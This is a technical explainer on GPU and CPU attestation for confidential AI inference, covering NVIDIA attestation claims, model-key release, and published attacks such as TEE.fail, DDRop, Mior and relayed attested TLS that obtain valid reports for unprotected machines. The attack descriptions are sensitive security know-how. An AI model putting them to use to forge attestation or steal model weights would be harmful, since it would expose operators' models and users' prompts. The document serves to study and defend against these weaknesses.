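| Secure boot | True | The GPU checks firmware before running it | Indirect |
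| Debug status | Disabled | Debugging facilities are off | Indirect |
| Measurement match | Success | Measurements agree with NVIDIA's reference values | Possible, but NVIDIA does not say |

Secure boot matters because firmware would probably turn on any encryption engine, and a customer wants that firmware to be NVIDIA's. But the H100 has secure boot and no memory encryption, so the secure boot claim can't show that the memory is encrypted.

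Debug status matters because a debugging port can let someone read data inside the chip, where it is plaintext, even if the memory is encrypted or access to it is restricted. Intel advises customers never to trust a debuggable TEE with secrets. Disabling debugging closes this route whether the GPU relies on memory encryption or access control.

Measurement match is the only claim that could depend on the state of memory encryption. If one of the hashes covers the setting that turns encryption on, a GPU with encryption off would fail the comparison. The token doesn't show whether any hash covers that setting, because it gives the result of all the comparisons as one word.

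No other field in the token states that memory is encrypted. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the guide to these tokens, defines 31 claims for each GPU in the latest version of the token. About twenty concern certificates, signatures, the nonce and the handling of the reference files. Eight identify the GPU, its firmware versions, its connections and the issuer of the token. Only secure boot, debug status and measurement match describe the state of the GPU. The two older versions of the token also have no field for memory encryption. The guide is slightly out of date, since it defines the architecture check as accepting only Ampere and Hopper, while Intel's sample from June 2026 shows a Blackwell GPU passing. That sample has no field for memory encryption either.

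None of the claims mentions confidential mode. NVIDIA's current software can also attest GPUs outside that mode, so a successful result doesn't prove that the mode is on. To check the mode, Google Cloud tells customers to run a command in the virtual machine and look for the reply "CC status: ON". NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for deploying proprietary models, relies on the same tool. The driver produces the reply without a signature from the GPU, so the reply is only as trustworthy as the driver.

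### What the measurements cover

The H100 has room for up to 64 measurements. In one report, a measurement was 48 bytes long, and 64 measurements of that size would total about 3 KB. These measurements have to represent the state of a chip with 80 GB of memory and a very large number of registers.

The H100's designers write that measuring all the registers, the video memory and the on-chip memories would ideally give a complete picture, but that this is impractical because there is too much state and generating reference values for it would be too complex. They chose instead to measure selected "high-value registers" and to show that the GPU had completed its set-up for confidential mode as expected. So the measurement match may well cover confidential mode implicitly, even though there is no explicit claim about it.

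Hashing a GPU's entire memory would not show whether that memory is encrypted. A GPU with memory encryption decrypts every read, so the hash would be of the plaintext and would be the same with encryption on or off. A useful measurement would have to cover the encryption engine's setting.

Outsiders can't tell from NVIDIA's reference files whether a valid report covers the encryption setting, because the files give the GPU measurements generic names with numbers. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*, which covers the chip for its newest GPU-to-GPU links, includes a table that describes what each numbered measurement contains, such as the hash of a particular piece of firmware. A similar table for the RTX PRO 6000 would show whether its reports cover the encryption setting.

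At least one measurement on Hopper GPUs depends on how the memory hardware is configured. NVIDIA can permanently disable a faulty memory channel on these GPUs by programming fuses on the chip. It warned that this repair changes the GPU's measurements, and that attestation then fails with several older drivers because they don't accept the change as legitimate. But a measurement that reflects which channels are in use doesn't establish whether their contents are encrypted.

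Another case shows how little a customer can learn from a failure. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, Google Cloud user lripoll96 (2026) published a token from an H100 with confidential mode on. The signature, nonce and certificates were all valid, but measurement 9 did not match. The mismatch appeared after the virtual machine rebooted, and only a full stop and start fixed it. The wrong value was the same on two occasions eleven days apart, so random corruption is unlikely to be the cause. The token labelled the measurement "Firmware", and the user had to ask NVIDIA what it stood for. Secure boot and debug status, two of the three claims about the GPU's state, were blank because of a known bug. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the mismatch as a known issue that Google and NVIDIA are working to fix.

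The customer also has to decide which claims to require. Intel notes that default policies generally check only whether the evidence can be verified, and that establishing trustworthiness takes a further policy. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* gives a short example of such a policy, meant to accept the machine if every device is a GPU and all the measurements match. The example doesn't check debug status, and it may not check the measurements either. It is written in Rego, a policy language in which any defined value other than false counts as true. The rule tests the measurement claim without comparing it with anything, so it would pass whether the claim's value is the text "success" or "fail". NVIDIA's software rejected the mismatch in lripoll96's case, so other checks would probably catch the problem. A customer writing their own policy should still compare the value with "success"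 and require debugging to be off.

### From a valid report to encrypted memory

No field in the signed report mentions memory encryption, so a verifier can only infer that the memory is encrypted.

1. The report comes from a genuine NVIDIA GPU of a certain design.
2. The GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA approves, with debugging off.
3. Confidential mode is on.
4. GPUs of this design encrypt their memory when confidential mode is on.
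5. Therefore, this GPU's memory is encrypted.

The signed report is good evidence for the first two steps. It may also support the third through the selected registers, and the driver's reply can add further evidence. The report provides no evidence for the fourth step, which depends entirely on what the manufacturer has published about the design.

The fourth step is false for the H100 because its HBM is unencrypted. A flawless report from an H100 shows that access control secures the compute protected region, so an operator who offers it as proof of memory encryption is mistaken.

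For the RTX PRO 6000, NVIDIA's release notes support the fourth step, so the argument succeeds if the notes are right. For the B200 in Intel's sample token, the argument can't be completed because NVIDIA has not said whether the HBM is encrypted. All three GPUs could produce reports with the same words in the same fields.

The hardware model matters because the architecture check wouldn't distinguish a B200 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are both Blackwell products. The model field should distinguish them, since the B200 uses HBM and the RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR, and the two memory types need chips with different memory controllers. But the field contains the name of a chip design, such as GB100, rather than NVIDIA's product name, so the customer has to match the two before looking up the documented guarantees.

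Even with an RTX PRO 6000, the fourth step describes how the design is supposed to behave. If a firmware error left the encryption engines off in some cards while everything else in confidential mode worked, the reports from those cards would differ from the rest only if a measurement covered that setting. NVIDIA could address this by adding a signed field for memory encryption to the report. The customer would still rely on NVIDIA's firmware to fill in the field correctly, but would have a statement about their specific card rather than the product in general.

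All of this evidence depends on NVIDIA, which installs the identity key, signs the firmware, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and answers the revocation queries. Census Labs, a security firm, tested Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation tools and services and found that the core procedures worked as expected. But it also found that outsiders can't independently verify the firmware on which the procedures depend, and that the way the reports are signed concentrates trust in the vendors. A customer who trusts NVIDIA's chips may not mind this much, but a valid report doesn't independently confirm what NVIDIA's documents say.

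### Joint reports on the CPU and GPU

The GPU's report does not cover the driver, the software in the CVM that controls the GPU, even though one of the two reference files is for the "driver". In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, along with the VBIOS and the fuses.

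The gap matters because the driver holds the session keys for data travelling to the GPU. A malicious driver could leak the keys, or copy the plaintext before encrypting it, without affecting the GPU's report. It could also misreport whether confidential mode is on. Only a report from the CPU can rule out a malicious driver, because it covers the software that the CVM started with.

Intel therefore describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE and recommends a joint report on the CPU and GPU. Software in the CVM collects evidence from the CPU and up to eight GPUs and sends it to Intel's verification service. Intel checks the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and includes NVIDIA's verdict in its own token. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel can use a local verifier to avoid the live request, but the verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference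 values and certificate status.

Companies have not yet agreed on a common format for joint results. In July 2026, engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA published an Internet-Draft, a working document for a possible internet standard. The draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), proposes a single token for Intel-based CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The token has one part for the CPU, one for the software in the virtual machine and one for each GPU. The customer is supposed to release secrets only if the verifier has established that every part is trustworthy and that the parts belong together.

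The format adds two claims. The first records whether the verifier could prove that the parts are bound to each other, and its value can be "unknown". This claim is meant to stop an operator from pairing a genuine CPU report with a GPU report from elsewhere. The second gives the purpose of the GPU's report. In the sample token, the purpose is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", which refers to confidential mode with encrypted staging buffers. A customer could use this value to tell such a report from one that a GPU produced for routine management, a distinction the 31 existing claims leave unclear. However, the value describes transfers between the CPU and the GPU, and the sample token has no field for GPU memory encryption.

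The proposal also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink. This would exclude any model split across several GPUs. A customer with such a model would need a format that also covered the links and switches between the GPUs.

The sample token shows why reading only the summary is not enough. Its overall status and the status of each part are "affirming", but the CPU's security level is "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories listed, and two groups of GPU measurements, for fuses and firmware, matched no reference values. The sample is only an illustration, and it identifies the same GPU as a Hopper chip in one place and a Blackwell chip in another. But if real tokens can also be "affirming" despite such problems, a customer with strict requirements will have to write a policy that checks the individual claims.

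### Releasing the model's key

A model owner can use attestation to control who gets the weights. NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which the owner sends the model's decryption key to a CVM only after verifying the CVM.

1. The owner encrypts the weights on a machine they control and uploads the ciphertext.
2. The operator starts a CVM, which creates a temporary pair of keys. The CVM sends the public key to the verifier with the evidence from the CPU and GPU.
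3. The owner's key service checks the resulting token against the owner's policy.
4. If the token passes, the service encrypts the model's key with the CVM's public key, so that only this CVM can recover it.
5. The CVM decrypts the weights, and the driver sends them to the GPU by the encrypted route.

NVIDIA's confidential container software uses a program called Trustee as its verifier and broker. NVIDIA tells customers to run Trustee in a trusted environment. An operator who controlled Trustee could approve any machine. By default, Trustee sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service for verification.

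Unlike a report alone, this arrangement gives some support to the fourth claim, that no readable copy exists elsewhere. If the operator has only ever had ciphertext, and the owner gives the key only to CVMs that pass, then any readable copy the operator has must have leaked from one of those CVMs or GPUs, or from the owner. This reasoning fails if the operator has ever had the plaintext weights, as when a company serves a model it developed and wants to assure users that their prompts are private.

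The owner's policy has to specify which software may receive the key. A genuine CVM with a genuine GPU could run a program that decrypts the weights and writes them to an ordinary disk. The hardware would report that program's hash accurately, but the key service could reject the program only if the policy listed the accepted hashes.

On an H100, the weights are in plaintext in HBM for as long as the model is running. An operator who releases the decryption key only after the hardware passes attestation can correctly say that the weights stay encrypted until then. This can also give the wrong impression that they stay encrypted in memory during inference.

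### A check at start-up and hours of inference

NVIDIA says attestation is "typically a one-time startup event", so it adds no delay to individual requests. The model may then run for hours or weeks. Kostal and colleagues state that their joint result reflects the machine's security only at the time the verifier collected the evidence. They assume that the hardware stays the same afterwards and that the cloud provider blocks changes such as plugging in another GPU. Their sample attestation token is valid for eight hours. In that time, a single H100 running the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier could generate about 1.4 million tokens of text for one user.

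The design of confidential mode offers some protection in the meantime. To switch the mode off, an operator has to reset the GPU, and the reset wipes its memory and destroys the session keys. The driver can't set up a new session without a reset. Trying to change the mode during inference would therefore crash the model instead of exposing it. While the driver and GPU can decrypt each other's messages, a customer who trusts both has reason to think that nobody has reset the GPU since start-up.

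This reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who takes over the GPU's firmware while it runs, or who changes a setting without a reset. A customer can guard against some of these cases by regularly asking for a new report, with a new nonce each time.

A new report adds little if the measurements in it are old. The nonce proves only that the GPU signed the report recently. According to the H100's designers, the part of the GPU that writes reports fetches measurements that other parts have already stored. If the GPU hashed a piece of firmware at start-up and never again, every later report would contain the same hash, even if an attacker had since altered the running firmware.

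Other measurements can record what has happened since. The hardware that stores them can extend a measurement instead of overwriting it. If *M* is the stored value and *e* describes a new event, the extended value is

*M′ = H(M ‖ e)*

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. Suppose that an attacker turned a protection off and later turned it back on, and that the GPU recorded both events. The setting would be back where it started, but the measurement would have changed twice, and nobody could feasibly find a further event that would restore the old value. A report at the end of the day would then reveal something that happened at noon.

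The designers say that the GPU measures and logs security events, error triggers and user policies, but that verifiers can't compare these with the reference values because there is no single correct history. A customer who checks only whether the measurements match the reference values might miss these log entries. NVIDIA has not published a list of the events, so it is unclear whether they would include a change to memory encryption on the RTX PRO 6000.

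Repeated checks also let the customer learn what NVIDIA has found out since the last check, even if the measurements haven't changed. If NVIDIA discovers that a GPU's key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate, and the next check will fail. A customer who checked only at start-up would keep sending data to the machine.

The right interval between reports depends on what is at risk. For prompts and activations, checking every ten minutes could limit the exposure to about ten minutes of traffic, if the report detects the attack. For weights, this would be far too slow, because an attacker with access to the plaintext could copy a 70 GB model in under 20 seconds, even at the speed of the encrypted PCIe link on early H100 systems. The next report might reveal the theft, but the owner can't take back a leaked key or model.

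Frequent checks also make false alarms more disruptive. If lripoll96's machine had been serving a model under a policy of shutting down after any failed report, each reboot would have stopped the service until someone fully stopped and restarted the virtual machine. The operator would be tempted to make an exception for measurement 9 without knowing which firmware it covers.

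## How valid reports have been obtained for unprotected machines

A customer who relies on a valid report assumes four things that the report can't confirm: the signing key has never left the chip, the chip recorded its own state correctly, the GPU in the report is the one running their model, and their connection ends at the same machine. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published attacks on all four assumptions. In each case, attestation succeeded even though the protection had failed.

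These attacks went through the CPU or the network connection, and none extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU. An attacker doesn't need the GPU's key to expose the customer's data, because the CVM handles that data before the GPU receives it.

### Stealing the CPU's signing key

Intel's TDX reports depend on SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, called enclaves, rather than whole virtual machines. On each server, one Intel-signed enclave holds a key used to certify the keys that sign reports. The enclave's data passes through DRAM, where memory encryption is its main protection against someone with physical access.

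Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue first exploited this in WireTap, an attack on SGX servers with older DDR4 memory, disclosed on 30 September 2025. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware. Intel's verification library accepted reports they forged with the key. They also used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain for private data, and received a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

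Four weeks later, the same group disclosed TEE.fail, which extends the attack to TDX and to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In a conference poster also titled *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that their interposer cost less than $1,000 as well. They built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and some companies that rely on TEEs had argued that these attacks needed an expensive laboratory.

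The interposer records only ciphertext. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could use the dictionary method described earlier to recover an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a cloud operator already has.

The server from which the researchers extracted the key had the status "UpToDate", which means that Intel's verification found nothing wrong with it. With the key, they could sign any TDX or SGX report on any machine, without a TEE. A verifier would still trace the signature back to Intel, but the signature no longer showed that a genuine chip had produced the report.

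For a model owner, the most serious consequence of a forged report is the release of the model's decryption key. If the owner's key service accepts the report, it sends the key to an operator who has no CVM, and the operator can decrypt the weights and copy them to an ordinary disk. WireTap stole Secret's shared secret in much the same way.

### Borrowing a report from another GPU

A stolen Intel key can't sign a GPU's report, so an operator also needs a valid report from NVIDIA hardware. In the TEE.fail attack, that report came from a GPU in a different computer. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press report on the attack, explains that NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. An operator can therefore present a genuine report from one GPU while running the workload on another.

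Chuang and colleagues tested this on two applications that use dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running software containers in TDX. One application hosts programming notebooks, and the other gives users access to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The researchers wrote that users would think the GPU was protecting their private chats when "in fact it is running in the clear".

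The verifier's nonce doesn't prevent this, because the operator can forward it to the borrowed GPU and get a new report back.

A genuine CVM would make borrowing GPU evidence much harder, because the CPU's report would identify the software that collected the evidence, and that software would attest the GPU it was actually using. Once the operator can forge the CPU's report, the customer can't reliably tell what software is running, so it could be a program that fetches its GPU evidence from elsewhere.

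The press report lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as affected. It does not mention the RTX PRO 6000, but the same method should work if that card's reports are not tied to a CVM either. An operator could then present a report from an RTX PRO 6000, which encrypts its memory, while running the model on a card that doesn't. Adding a signed field showing whether memory is encrypted wouldn't help, because the field would describe the RTX PRO 6000 rather than the card running the model.

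Chuang and colleagues also found that protecting the attestation keys would not be enough. They read another of Secret's keys directly from an enclave without forging anything. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a CVM. The server had AMD's ciphertext hiding feature, which keeps the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory but has no effect on a device attached to the memory bus. The CPU's report can be accurate even while an attacker reads the CVM's secrets this way.

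### Genuine chips that sign false measurements

Other attacks change what the chip signs instead of targeting the signing keys. An early example is Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere disclosed on the same day as WireTap. Their active interposer interfered with memory traffic instead of only recording it, making two addresses lead to the same memory. Intel and AMD check for this when a server boots, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer could create the overlap once the machine was running. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, summarizes the results as plaintext access to SGX memory and falsified attestation for AMD's SEV-SNP.

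Battering RAM worked only on DDR4 because DDR5 uses a different command format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that makes a DDR5 module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The processor later reads the old ciphertext, which still decrypts correctly, and neither TDX nor SEV-SNP checks whether the data is current.

The parts for one interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. An attacker needs one short visit to install it and does the rest in software, using control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server). The device runs at full memory speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which gave an observant customer or operator some chance of noticing.

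The researchers demonstrated two ways to defeat attestation on TDX.

In the first, they switched someone else's CVM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and then restored the original contents. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success. The CVM kept running, and its attestation status did not change. Its report would correctly identify the software that had started, but the customer would be wrong to conclude that the hypervisor couldn't read the CVM's memory.

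In the second, they attacked a CVM of their own, which could contain any software they liked. They replaced its launch measurement, a hash of its initial contents, with the measurement of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report containing the false hash. An operator could connect such a CVM to a real H100 in confidential mode and would not need to borrow a GPU report. The GPU's report would be true, but the software in the CVM could copy every prompt before encrypting it for the GPU.

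TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode, which has stronger integrity checks, prevents the first attack but not the second, because the attacker's CVM and its launch measurement are encrypted under the attacker's own key. DDRop can also disrupt protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX.

Mior, an attack by a team at ETH Zurich, achieved similar results on AMD hardware without an interposer. *Mior* (2026), the team's page on the attack, calls it "software-only", but it requires a PCIe device that the attacker controls, such as a graphics card. An AI server is likely to have one. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS.

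The attack targets SEV-SNP's page-ownership table, which AMD's security processor fills in when the server starts. The team redirected some of those writes to the device, so part of the real table stayed uninitialized, but start-up still finished without an error. The hypervisor could then change the protections meant to restrict it.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two experiments on one Zen 5 server processor. In the first, researchers turned on debugging for a CVM whose settings prohibited it, then read and changed its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In the second, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding on. The researchers believe the older Zen 3 and Zen 4 generations may also be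 vulnerable, but had no equipment to test them.

The researchers point out that Mior is within AMD's threat model, because SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the BIOS may be hostile. AMD therefore could not dismiss it as a physical attack. AMD released new SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Customers have to get the BIOS update from the server maker, and cloud customers depend on the operator to install it.

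Mior was at least the third attack to corrupt this table during start-up. *RMPocalypse*, disclosed in October 2025, also enabled debugging and bypassed attestation. Some of the same researchers followed it with Fabricked. AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, which exploits a separate flaw. This record suggests that a report from a fully updated AMD server is good evidence that no known attack was used, but weaker evidence that the table is sound.

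An attacker may not need to alter any measurement. In Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, a team from ETH Zurich and Google used a timing flaw in AMD processors to recover a disk-encryption key from a test CVM. The attack required only control of the hypervisor. Model weights often start on an encrypted disk, so such a key could be enough to steal them. The test was somewhat artificial, however, because the team modified the CVM's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They argue that a real hypervisor could pause the CVM at the same point by stepping through its execution.

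### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Even if a report is accurate, the customer must also make sure that their prompts go to the machine it describes. Ordinary TLS encrypts a connection to whoever holds the right certificate, who may be the operator. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the customer can check that the connection ends inside a TEE.

Many designs send the report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The server includes something from the handshake in the report, such as its public key or a nonce from the client, to show that the report belongs to this connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven such methods with ProVerif, a program that checks mathematical models of security protocols. All seven allowed relay attacks, in which a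 client accepts a report from a different machine than the one it is connected to.

In the simplest case, as with a borrowed GPU report, the attacker presents a genuine machine's report as its own. If the report is tied only to the client's nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to the genuine machine and pass its report back to the client. The client then sends its data to the attacker.

Tying the report to the server's public key makes this harder because the attacker must also obtain the matching private key, which the genuine machine creates for the connection. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*, a vulnerability database entry, lists this as a condition for attacking Cocos AI, one of the affected products. Sardar (2026) notes in slides that the key might leak through a bug, or that someone else might have it because they supplied it while the software was running.

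This condition matters because an attacker with the private key has already broken part of the CVM's protection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) omits this condition and makes the attack sound easier than it is. But keys can leak, as TEE.fail showed by recovering a signing key from OpenSSL inside a running CVM. An attested connection is supposed to limit the damage from a leaked key by tying the customer to one machine, but it doesn't do so in these designs.

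SC Media also describes diversion, in which a connection meant for a legitimate server silently goes to a compromised one. Sardar and colleagues treat diversion and relay as separate problems. They started from a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion and found that relay attacks still worked.

The affected software includes Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, because the keys that protect application data do not exist until the handshake is nearly over. A report made during the handshake therefore can't be tied to those keys. A later report can include a value that only the two ends of the finished connection could calculate.

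Several developers accepted the findings. Cocos AI published a security advisory in March 2026, and its *TLS and TEEs* discusses the limits of its design. In September, Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable that month. Later in September, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed only versions before 1.16.0, which suggests that Edgeless Systems has since fixed the problem in Contrast.

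Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS "one of the weakest links" in confidential computing, partly because the flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, higher than the hardware attacks they list. That comparison isn't very informative, because TEE.fail can expose far more than one connection but has no score, since the chip makers do not count it as a vulnerability.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

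The vendors' answers depend mainly on whether an attack requires someone to touch the server.

| Attack | Access needed | What the verifier wrongly accepts | Vendors' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | An interposer and control of the host | A forged CPU report and another machine's GPU report | Out of scope |
| DDRop | One short visit, then control of the hypervisor and BIOS | A false launch measurement | The same exclusion would apply |
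| Mior | Control of the hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | A false launch measurement | Firmware updates |
| Relayed TLS | A position on the network and, in some designs, a leaked private key | A genuine report from another machine | Software updates from several developers |

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results of TEE.fail. Intel acknowledged that the research covers its recent Xeon processors but said it still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

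There is a reasonable case for this position. Large cloud providers guard their data centres. A customer who trusts the guards may still want protection from other tenants or from an intruder who takes over the host remotely, and confidential computing can provide it. Stronger memory encryption would also use memory and bandwidth on every server, including those no attacker will ever reach.

The researchers reply that companies use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that the attacker could be a technician, a government that compels access, or someone who tampers with the server during delivery. KU Leuven (2025) makes a similar point about Battering RAM and says the attack can leave no trace. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud".

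Both sides therefore agree that the hardware does not protect against a determined operator with physical access, but they disagree about whether customers have been led to expect that protection. A provider that says even its own staff can't read customers' prompts is promising more than Intel and AMD do.

The exclusion is harder to defend for attacks that steal signing keys, because their effects aren't limited to one building. Suppose an intruder has taken over the software of a well-guarded data centre but can't enter the building. They could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to forge reports for machines in the data centre. The guards wouldn't protect the customer from this unless the verifier also checked which server the key belonged to.

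### Which repairs have shipped

Some of these weaknesses already have fixes, and others will need new processors.

| Repair | What it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD firmware updates | Mior | SEV firmware released; platform firmware planned for December |
| Attestation after the TLS handshake | Relayed reports | In use at Privasys |
| Key revocation | Forgery with a key known to be stolen | Available |
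| Evidence of location | Interposers outside trusted data centres | Some blockchain networks are adopting it |
| Tying the GPU's report to the CVM | Borrowed GPU reports | Proposed in a draft format |
| TDISP | Borrowed GPU reports | Linux support still in development |
| Freshness in memory encryption | DDRop and Battering RAM | Absent from TDX and SEV-SNP |

A chip maker can revoke a stolen key only if it knows about the theft. TEE.fail took a key from a server whose status was "UpToDate", and nothing about the forged reports would have alerted Intel. Revocation doesn't help against DDRop or Mior either, because the keys are still in the chip. For Mior, a customer can instead require recent firmware. Sardar and colleagues note that AMD derives its signing key partly from the firmware version, so a server with old firmware shouldn't be able to pass as an updated one. It isn't clear whether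 the August firmware is enough without the platform update.

Attestation identifies a processor but not its location, a gap that *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes and that location evidence addresses. Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, observes that the report looks the same whether the machine is in a major data centre or a garage. *Proof of Cloud* proposes that the provider vouch that the machine is in its data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which customers list the individual processors they know to be in secure places and send secrets only to those, so a key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless.

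Both approaches work well for a customer who trusts a large cloud company but not the smaller firm renting its machines. They do little for a customer who distrusts the cloud company itself, because the evidence is that company's own statement. They also can't detect an interposer that a technician has installed in a listed server.

Tying a GPU's report to a CVM would directly address borrowing. Kostal and colleagues proposed a joint token that would record whether the verifier could prove this connection, but the token is still a draft. TDISP would provide a stronger connection in hardware. The GPU has to prove its identity before the CVM accepts it, and the CPU's trusted firmware then keeps the GPU assigned to that CVM.

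Blackwell supports TDISP, but some of the software is unfinished. According to a description of an October talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), developers are still adding AMD's version to Linux in stages, and the current stages cover basic functions.

Neither repair would fully stop an operator with a stolen CPU key. The customer learns about the connection between the CPU and GPU mostly from the CPU's side, where the operator can forge the report. Even if the GPU signed the identity of its partner, the operator could attach a real GPU to a fake CVM. The GPU would still protect its own memory, but the fake CVM could read every prompt and answer. Securing the CPU's keys therefore has to come before either repair.

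Preventing these attacks requires better memory encryption. Freshness checks would detect the old data that DDRop relies on, and encryption that never repeats a ciphertext would stop attackers from building the dictionary used in TEE.fail. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers had both, but they could protect only up to 512 MB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these guarantees on servers to support up to 1 TB. Battering RAM concludes that a defence would require a fundamental redesign.

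Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine in current CPUs with a microcode update, the usual way of fixing a processor after it has been sold. Servers already in use will therefore remain exposed to interposers until their owners replace them.

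## Tests run in software

Customers who would rather not rely on NVIDIA's documents or signed reports might try to test the memory themselves. They can run many software tests cheaply on a rented machine, but most of these tests give the same result whether or not the memory is encrypted.

### Why programs read plaintext either way

A customer's program cannot determine whether GPU memory is encrypted from the values that ordinary reads return. If the program stores the number 42 on an H100, the HBM holds 42 as plaintext, and the program reads back 42. On an RTX PRO 6000 with encryption on, the hardware encrypts the number on its way to memory and decrypts it on its way back, so the program also reads back 42. Designers make memory encryption invisible in this way so that existing software can run without changes.

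If a user asks a language model whether its memory is encrypted, the answer isn't evidence, even if it happens to be right. The model works on numbers that the hardware has already decrypted, and it has no access to the state of the memory cells. It will produce a plausible answer from its training data and the operator's instructions.

Software can see ciphertext only by reading memory through a route that skips decryption. AMD's CPUs provide one under SEV-SNP, where the hypervisor can read a CVM's pages but gets only ciphertext. Someone who controls the whole server can store a known value in the CVM, read the same page from the host and compare the two. The corresponding route on an H100 would be the host's window into GPU memory. In confidential mode, the firewalls close that window to protect the data, which also prevents the host from checking whether the data is encrypted.

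### Scanning the H100 from the host

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested what a hostile host can see. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, and they assigned one GPU to a CVM. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and used modified libraries to watch the closed-source software from outside.

The first test covered the GPU's control registers, which the host normally reaches through a 16 MB window called BAR0. A program read the whole window four bytes at a time, once with confidential mode off and once with it on, making 4,194,304 reads each time.

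| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Another value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Since the firewall returns zero for hidden fields, an attacker can't easily tell them from unused ones. NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do, so the researchers could not say whether the remaining fields are harmless. They called on NVIDIA to explain what these fields are for and why the host needs them.

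The scan is good evidence that the firewall works, but not that the memory is encrypted. The firewall rejects a request before it reaches the memory, so the host would get the same result whether the data there was ciphertext or, as on the H100, plaintext.

A customer would also have trouble repeating the scan on a rented machine, because it has to run on the host, which the operator controls. They could buy an H100 and scan that, but they would learn about the design rather than the machine that runs their model.

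### Six routes between the CVM and the GPU

Software can read ciphertext in the staging buffers because the buffers are in ordinary host memory. Gu and colleagues found six data paths between the CVM and the GPU and examined each one.

| Route | What they did | What the host can still learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Decoded 1,588 command types and dumped the buffers from the hypervisor | Message headers are in plaintext, and changing them could reorder, repeat or drop commands |
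| Memory transfers through that processor | Timed 4,394 transfers | Large transfers take noticeably longer |
| Memory fault reports | Caused faults on purpose | A pointer shows when a new fault arrives |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU | Reconstructed the sequence of steps from the drivers | Some queue data and completion signals are in plaintext |
| Wiping freed memory | Traced the code that signs the commands | Wipe commands are readable, and completion signals can be altered |
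| Ordinary GPU programs, through NVIDIA's CUDA software | Intercepted calls to an encryption library | Unknown |

The exposed command headers are easy to find. The buffers include a table of memory addresses whose first entry is the table's own address. An attacker can scan the CVM's memory for a page that begins with its own address, then follow the table to every message. The messages' contents are encrypted and authenticated, so the attacker can't read or forge them, but the header gives the number of parts in a message, which can be enough to identify the type of command.

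The timing signal is weaker. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time because most of it was fixed overhead for each request, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer could therefore guess the size of a transfer but not its contents.

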